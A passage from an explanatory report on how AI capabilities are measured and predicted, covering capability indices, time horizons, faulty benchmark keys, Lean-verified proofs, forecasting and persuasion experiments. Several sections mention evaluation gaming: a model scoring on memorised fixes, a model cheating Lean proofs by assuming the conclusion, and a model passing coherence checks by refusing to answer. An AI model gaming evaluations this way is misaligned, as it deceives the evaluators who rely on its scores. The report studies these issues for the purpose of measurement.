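where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). This is the same S-shaped curve that Paquin and Jain fitted to single questions, applied to whole benchmarks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α<sub>*b*</sub> is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale.

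For example, the researchers put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

Two models can be placed on the scale without taking the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value.

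The formula fits the known scores well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the researchers fitted it to those same scores, so the 81% measures how well one number summarises old results without testing whether it can predict new ones.

The method also can't predict anything about a new benchmark until some models have taken it, because it estimates the benchmark's difficulty and slope from their scores. Even then, the first estimates are unreliable. If almost every model scores near zero, all the results lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. Someone who relied on it would probably expect progress on the newest benchmarks to come later than it does.

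According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that these equal steps come from the assumptions behind the formula. IQ has the same problem, since going from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. This is a good reason to be careful with claims that progress is speeding up, but it matters less for predicting scores, because the formula turns an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark.

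*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, applies the same idea to individual tasks. Each task's difficulty is the index value at which an AI agent passes it half the time. The benchmark also considers how far each attempt beat or missed a human reference solution, so a near miss counts for more than a bad failure. The human solution has no place on the scale because it can't beat itself. The index ranks the agents in almost the same order as their simple pass rates, so its main advantage is putting tasks and agents on the same scale.

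### Why benchmark scores rise together

One number can summarise many benchmarks because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. So a benchmark score typically predicts scores in other categories almost as well as it predicts scores in its own.

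Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released at the same time, but both improve by one standard deviation a year. The correlation between the skills is then 0.75 among models released evenly over six years, but only 0.08 among models released evenly over one year. A customer choosing between two of this year's models could therefore learn much less from a benchmark than the overall correlation suggests.

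Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further patterns. Every benchmark has a positive weight on the first component, which captures about half the variance in scores. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

The second component is only borderline significant, but it is easy to interpret. Models that rank high on it are good at operating software and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five are from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues saw something similar in the errors of their formula. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's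 Gemini models did the reverse.

There are two possible explanations for the large first component. One is that a single underlying ability makes models better at everything, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world. The other is that models have many separate abilities and developers work on all of them because customers want them all, which it calls the "contingent" world. Krakauer (2026) draws a related distinction in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, saying that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has.

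Existing benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. But on a new kind of task, a model with a high index should do well in the deep world, while in the contingent world it should do well only if its developer has trained it for something similar. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics.

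A better test would be to give models an unusual benchmark they hadn't trained on and see whether the scores follow the index. But developers rarely reveal what they train on, so outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test when it came out, and models' success on the original ARC-AGI puzzles didn't carry over to its games. This supports the contingent view, but only to a degree, because designers built the games to be hard for models, and unusual tasks that models can already do get less attention.

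A single scale works even less well when it has to include people. Most people score almost perfectly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimates four abilities for each model and each group of people, roughly corresponding to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. Using four abilities predicts scores left out of the fit much better than using one.

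The analysis is limited because the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores. Repeated runs gave different answers, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, ten runs split six to four on where to place the human groups. In the six, the best models of August 2026 had probably passed the average person at abstract puzzles, but in the other four they hadn't.

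### Predicting from size and training

Developers can also predict scores from how they build a model. Researchers found that a model's loss on new text falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and its computation in the right proportions. Benchmark scores can't rise for ever in this way, so Owen (2024) used an S-shaped curve,

*b* = σ(β log *c* + α),

where *b* is the score and *c* is the amount of computation in training. Anyone with scores from several small models can estimate α and β and then predict the score of a larger one.

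Predicting performance from computation is less accurate when the models come from different developers, because some use computation more efficiently than others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how Ruan and colleagues (2024) addressed this with "observational scaling laws". They took the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and used principal component analysis to reduce them to three numbers per model, which together captured 96.7% of the variance. They then used these numbers in the S-shaped curve in place of computation. Each model family has its own rate for turning computation into capability, so the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, for instance, share one rate. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones better than computation or size did.

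Some abilities had seemed impossible to predict in this way. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and it appeared at a certain scale. On one task in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), models seemed unable to do the task at all until training reached about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, when their accuracy suddenly began to rise. This worried people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

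Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers mark answers can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right independently. With 50% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% at 70% accuracy and 35% at 90%. The model has improved steadily, but a researcher who marks only whole answers sees almost no improvement at first and then a steep rise.

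This explains how a jump can appear without any sudden change inside the model, but users often need the whole answer to be right, so for them the jump is real. The explanation is most useful to a forecaster who can measure partial progress, such as accuracy per digit, while the final score is still near zero. Ruan and colleagues' method could predict performance on some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, so at least some jumps are predictable. But a forecaster must already have the task and some results that differ between weaker models, so the method doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

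Kearns found that size alone is a limited predictor of a model's scores. He used 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied multiple-choice puzzles. The number of parameters explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. The share was lowest for a puzzle about who is lying and highest for one about humorous misspellings of film and band names. Removing the effect of size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size only partly explains why scores rise together.

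### The structured capabilities model

Kearns argues that earlier methods do not properly separate a model's size from its abilities. A plain factor model does not include size, so its largest factor may mostly reflect size. Observational scaling laws include size or computation but not measurement error. Principal component analysis treats everything that affects scores as ability, including quirks such as a benchmark's answer format.

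Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. A model with *n* parameters has capabilities *s*, which produce its benchmark scores *b*:

*s* = *w* log *n* + *u*,

*b* = *Ls* + *e*.

Here *w* is how strongly size affects each capability, *u* is the part of a capability that size doesn't explain, *L* is how much each benchmark depends on each capability, and *e* is error. Kearns first transforms the scores to undo the S-shaped curve, so the rest of the calculation can be linear.

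In the plain factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These three made some sense as abilities. One was strongest on simple counting and reading formulas, another on sarcasm and common sense, and the third on keeping track of several steps.

Kearns concludes that the single large factor was an illusion, and that including size revealed this. But when he transformed the scores and left size out, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the large factor seems to have disappeared because he allowed for the S-shaped curve, not because he included size.

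He also tested prediction by setting aside each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating every model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models on the held-out task to learn how it depends on those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for model size alone.

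Using other benchmark scores is therefore much better than using size alone. The evidence that the structured model beats observational scaling laws is weak. The structured model did better on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of the total difference came from one task, on which both methods did badly. The hidden tasks were multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection as the other tasks, so success on them doesn't show that either method would work on a different kind of task.

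### Matching abilities to demands

All these methods use the results of many models to estimate what a benchmark measures. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead start from what each question requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

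The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on. The researchers then ran 15 models on all the questions.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided no other demand is higher. The natural science estimate, for example, uses the 3,785 questions where scientific knowledge was the highest demand or tied for highest. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. Adding many more level-5 questions would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because ability depends on the success rate at each level, not the number of questions. Adding other models to the comparison wouldn't change it either.

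The researchers illustrate the method with a model that has four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but they predict that it will fail because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. A single overall score could easily lead someone to wrongly predict success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25. Comparing the abilities separately also shows that the model would need a stronger second ability, or a version of the task that needs less of it, to succeed.

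For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, a statistical predictor more complicated than this comparison. They trained one for each model on the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and so does using the model's average score, because that gives every question the same probability.

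The demand ratings were compared with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One was a Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other used numerical representations of the words.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

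The predictor had not seen any of the test questions in any column. For familiar tasks, it had trained on other questions from the same task. For the other two columns, its training excluded whole tasks or whole benchmarks.

The demand ratings have a clear advantage on new benchmarks, but an AUROC of 0.75 still means many wrong predictions. AUROC also fell more for the stronger o1, from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, than for GPT-4o, from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. They expect harder and more varied questions to improve the predictions, but they haven't shown this yet.

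A separate team has used the rubrics to test models with fewer questions. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) rated each question on 16 of the scales and picked a small set that covered the range of demands. Using 0.25% of the questions on a public leaderboard, they estimated a model's full score with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. For Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, they needed 2% of the questions for an average error of 2.9 points. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about the questions, but it is much easier than predicting performance on a new task because the model has already answered some questions from the same benchmark.

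### Abilities that people lack

The rubrics may have trouble measuring abilities that people lack. Their general abilities come from a list that drew on human psychology, the study of animals and work on AI. The designers left out some human traits, such as working memory, because these reveal little about AI systems. But they also required that people be able to understand every scale and tell its levels apart. To add a scale for an ability no person has, someone would first have to notice the ability, then write example questions for each level.

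Failures that only models have raise the same problem. For example, ciphers with shifts of 2 and 3 would probably get the same rating on almost every scale, although GPT-4 did far worse with a shift of 2. The scale for unusual questions might separate them, but it is meant to identify questions that a model could have memorised. It doesn't directly measure whether the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text.

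The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to build tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that AI may need different tests. Studies that try to identify abilities from scores alone haven't produced an agreed list. One found three factors in the scores of 29 models, while another found that a single general factor accounted for most of the variation in scores across 591 models.

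Evaluators could still use the rubrics to look for abilities the rubrics don't cover. If a model does much better or worse than predicted on a group of questions, and those questions share a feature that no rubric covers, that feature could become a new scale. But prediction errors wouldn't reveal an ability that none of the 20 benchmarks draws on.

### How long the task takes a person

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

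*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person needs and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the length of the task for a person, not how long the model works.

A model with a long 50% horizon can have a much shorter horizon at a higher success rate. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives a horizon of *h*/4<sup>1/β</sup>. If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour, and the 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. So two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. The 50% figure is reasonable for someone who can check the result and try again, but not for someone who needs the first attempt to work.

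Benchmark scores predict the horizon fairly well. Ho and colleagues took horizons that METR had published and used about 60% of the models to find the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58),

where *C* is a model's capability on their scale. On the remaining models, the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A typical single benchmark explained 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than simply guessing the average, although it tests coding. For GPT-4 the formula gives just under 4 minutes, and for GPT-5 about 3 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put them at 3.5 minutes and about 3.6 hours.

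This result is weaker evidence than it seems because newer models have both higher scores and longer horizons, so almost any measure that rises over time would correlate with the horizon. The formula is also sensitive to small errors. Raising a model's capability score by 0.1, less than a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, makes the predicted horizon 45% longer.

A time horizon applies only to the kind of task METR tested, and METR's tasks lean towards coding (see the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). A model that succeeds half the time on programming tasks that take a person four hours may fail at something a person does in minutes, such as working out the controls of an ARC-AGI-3 game.

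Even within one field, the time a task takes people depends on both its length and its difficulty. If a model succeeds at 99% of easy one-minute tasks and its errors are independent, it has about an even chance of completing a chain of them that takes a person just over an hour. The same model might never solve a hard problem that takes a person ten minutes. Zhou and colleagues measure length on its own scale, so a question with ten simple sums is no harder on their other scales than a question with one.

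By 2026, the best models had become too good for METR's tasks to measure accurately. When METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that March, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, evaluators need both shorter and longer tasks. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

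*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes a correction METR made in March 2026, which lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Longer tasks would raise the longest time horizon the tests can measure, but evaluators would need to know how long skilled people take on them, and timing even one attempt at a task that takes several weeks is expensive.

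### How people predict what a model can do

Most users try a few questions and judge from the answers what else a model can do, without ever seeing an index or a time horizon. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes how Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these judgements. They use the term "human generalisation function" for how someone who sees a person or model answer one question changes their belief about how that person or model would answer another.

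The researchers showed people a question that a person or a language model had got right or wrong, then asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected nearly 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks. Participants predicted other people's answers well but were much worse at predicting a model's. For example, someone who sees a model invert a matrix may assume it can do simple arithmetic, which is a safe assumption about a person because people learn arithmetic first.

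Participants changed their beliefs more after a wrong answer than after a right one. They also tended to think that a model's answers to simple questions were little help in predicting how it would do on complex ones. When wrong answers were weighted more heavily, smaller models did better than very large ones such as GPT-4.

A less capable model can leave a user better off because it is easier to judge. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer is worth −10. A large model answers the user's trial question correctly, so the user relies on it for related questions and it gets 80% of them right. The average result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 per question. A small model fails the trial question, so the user does the work without it and loses nothing.

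Rambachan and his colleagues suggest that people may get better at predicting a model's performance as they gain experience with models. Experience helps most when the pattern of errors stays the same, but so far the pattern has changed. A user who learned in 2023 that GPT-4 failed at second-letter acronyms would have been wrong to expect the same of o1 a year and a half later.

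## How can ability be measured when no person can do the task?

The methods for predicting a model's scores all start from older scores, most of which come from comparing the model's answers with a key that people wrote. This works while the people know more than the model. Once the best systems' scores bunch just below the maximum, which evaluators call saturation, mistakes in the key start to matter more than mistakes by the models.

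Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, and a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. A model that answers half of all questions correctly scores 47.5%, and the faulty key accounts for only 2.5 of the 52.5 points it loses. A model that answers 98% correctly scores about 93%, and the faulty key accounts for about 5 of the 7 points it loses. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while one that had learned to repeat the key writers' mistakes could score 100%.

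### Faulty answer keys

Experts wrote and vetted the mathematics problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, on 12 June. Across the whole set of 350 problems, Epoch AI had corrected 135 and removed 12, or 42% in total. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch AI's posts, scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much any of them could do.

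The same thing has happened in programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model has to fix a bug in a program, and the fix counts only if it passes tests the model can't see. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

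If those 82 problems were impossible, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%. But a model that has memorized the original fixes can score higher than a flawless programmer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning a setting that the tests required but the problem description left out, and it also mentioned the later software version that introduced that setting. Scores near the top of this benchmark therefore depend heavily on what a model saw in training.

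OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems, because only about 70% of the problems were sound. Some of the broken problems had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

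### Answers that a machine can check

A program can sometimes check an answer that nobody knew in advance. In Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, the solutions are objects such as graphs or polynomials, which are hard to find but easy for a computer to test. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician then confirms each solution before it counts. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

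Most open questions in mathematics require a proof instead. Evaluators can have a model write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain how to guard against cheating. For example, a model could add the conclusion as an assumption or redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivially true. A program called Comparator rejects such attempts and checks the whole proof again in a clean copy of Lean.

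People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, but they don't have to follow the proof. A model can therefore get credit for a proof that no person yet understands. The method works for any question that can be stated using the definitions in Lean's library.

Writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to a famous geometry problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library. A model may therefore score low on a Lean benchmark because it has trouble with formalisation rather than with mathematics.

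Running code is a weaker check because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. It works better for properties such as speed, which evaluators can measure without knowing how fast the best possible program would be.

Checking a proof written in ordinary language takes an expert, but experts can often follow proofs they couldn't have found. In the second round of a project called First Proof, thirty referees graded 39 submissions from AI systems on ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the graders met for two days to do what normally takes half a year or more. They accepted proofs with minor flaws, and some answers were borderline.

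### Problems nobody has solved

AI companies have announced solutions to several open problems, but the mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that such announcements are poor evidence of how capable the models are. Companies often don't reveal how many problems a model failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to supply this information.

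Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he picked 68 that seemed especially interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model could try each problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean without human help.

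A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in less systematic attempts by Epoch AI, which often used larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

One of the three extra problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and is slightly more compact, since its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that for some constant *c* above zero, the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least *c* × 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which would limit how compact the sets can be. Astra disproved this by showing that however small *c* is, some set has a largest number below *c* × 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

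A model that solves an open problem has found something new, but people might have been able to find it too. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on known methods. Bloom mostly chose problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so solving them is better evidence of unusual ability, but he warns that some may have surprisingly simple solutions.

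Failure on these problems is also hard to interpret, because a model that fails once on a $300 budget may still be able to solve the problem. Astra's cheaper disproof of the 1931 conjecture cost $405, so it didn't count towards the 3%. Astra solved two of the other problems in only one of three attempts.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. That release didn't follow the benchmark's rules, so the rise from 2 to 17 solved problems isn't a rise in benchmark score. Future models may also learn the published solutions in training. Epoch AI can leave those problems out when it compares models, but the benchmark then shrinks with every problem solved.

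### Waiting for the answer

When a model forecasts an event, nobody can know the answer, so evaluators wait to see what happens and then score the forecast. They usually use the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a model's score can keep improving after it has passed the best human forecasters.

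Luck makes small differences in forecasting skill hard to detect. Suppose several unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, and it would take about 340 events for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. Evaluators also don't know the true chances, so they can't tell how close a forecaster is to the best possible score.

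Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models' training data end at different dates. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) points out that a stronger model may get a worse Brier score than a weaker one if the stronger model's training data ended earlier and so included less of the recent news.

Forecasting can test judgement about politics or business, as long as the question will have a clear answer by a certain date. It can't easily test advice, because nobody sees what would have happened if a government or company had done something else. Scientists can also ask a model to predict the result of an experiment. If they have already run the experiment but haven't published the result, they can mark the prediction immediately.

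### Contests with experts

Evaluators can also have a model compete directly with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this for persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then had a typed conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. They weren't told which it was, and they rated the proposal again afterwards. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

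| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching gave 43 of them another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The gain from coaching was small enough to be chance. (The last row compares the debaters only with AI in the same experiment. On that basis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

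Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI was better than the debaters at writing a lot of arguments quickly, but probably not at choosing what to put in a short message.

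In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6p. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, they no longer detected either effect on giving. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

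The participants' own ratings and gifts decide this contest, so no judge has to recognise a good argument. The same design would work for negotiation or any game with a winner. But the result depends on the rules and on which experts the researchers recruit. Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced salespeople or politicians might do better. All the conversations were between strangers, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in text they had prepared.

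### Catching errors without knowing the truth

A consistency check can prove that a model has made a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from rules that the true answers must obey. If a model's answers to a set of related questions break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose a model gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not winning. The two should add up to 100%. Replacing them with 60% and 40% lowers the sum of the two Brier scores from 0.34 to 0.32 if the party wins, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. The new forecasts are better either way, so we know before the election that the old ones were faulty, though not which of the two was further off. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes later work that measures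 inconsistency by how much the forecasts could be improved whatever the outcome.

In the 2023 tests, the sum of GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation was more than 20 points away from 100% in 10.9% of pairs. GPT-4 also strongly violated a check based on Bayes' rule in 58.8% of cases. When the researchers told it to also consider the opposite question, the failures on negation fell to 2.9%, but it didn't improve on the other checks. A model can therefore improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

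Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, and found that a novice could prove some of its individual decisions wrong. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Leela's evaluation usually changed little, but in about one position in 1,100 it moved by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended.

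A model can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. A model that gives an event a 90% chance and its negation 10% passes even if the event almost never happens. A model that always answers 50% to both also passes. Models can also pass by refusing to answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) found that a ranking based only on logical coherence would put the small model Qwen2.5-3B first, although it gave a definite answer to only 7.4% of the questions.

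In practice, though, more consistent models have tended to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that some of its checks correlated strongly with Brier scores. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability. For example, if the chance of rain is 50%, and a match has a 60% chance of being cancelled in rain and 10% otherwise, its overall chance of being cancelled must be 35%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models, and persistent incoherence was a sign of a wrong answer.

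Researchers can confirm this link only on questions whose answers they know or later learn. For harder questions, they have to assume it still holds, and it might not if developers train models to pass the checks. *Revealed Rationality* cites a more encouraging case, in which a model trained on the outcomes of forecasts became more consistent, even though consistency was not a goal of the training.

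### Judgement, strategy and taste

Evaluators can measure ability far above the human level only where the score doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. This is possible in mathematics, games and parts of programming, and in persuasion and forecasting if the evaluators can run enough trials. It mostly isn't possible in long-term strategy, because a company picks one plan, waits years for the result and never finds out how the alternatives would have gone. Even on tasks with clear results, METR's time horizons become unreliable above 16 hours.

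Taste is harder still to measure. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find problems worth solving, which is often the harder part of mathematical research. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom says that mathematicians' tastes differ widely. If a model had better taste than all of them, they might well mark it down whenever it disagreed with them, just as a right answer loses marks when the answer key is wrong.

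The known superhuman results come mainly from fields with reliable checks, for two possible reasons. Models may be just as strong in other fields, where nobody can show it. Or they may be stronger in the fields with reliable checks, because developers use the same kinds of checks to reward models in training. Both are probably true to some extent, and test scores alone can't show how much each contributes.

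A superhuman result in one field is therefore weak evidence about the others. Even within mathematics, a strong result on one test can mislead. After OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, the benchmark's lead mathematician expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, a related model that scored 32% using a programming tool, was far below that standard. Those models are long out of date, but Epoch AI still warns that progress on Erdős problems may not match progress in mathematics as a whole.

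Knowing how a model got a result helps us predict where else it will do well. The AI's lead in persuasion came from writing quickly, so we might expect a similar lead in other typed exchanges where the volume of information matters. The result is much weaker evidence about a conversation between friends, or a negotiation that depends on one well-judged sentence. Similarly, a model that finds proofs by making many attempts and checking each one may do well at other tasks where it can make many attempts and check them reliably. A diplomat who gets only one attempt has much less reason to rely on that model.

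## Why do tests miss abilities a model already has?

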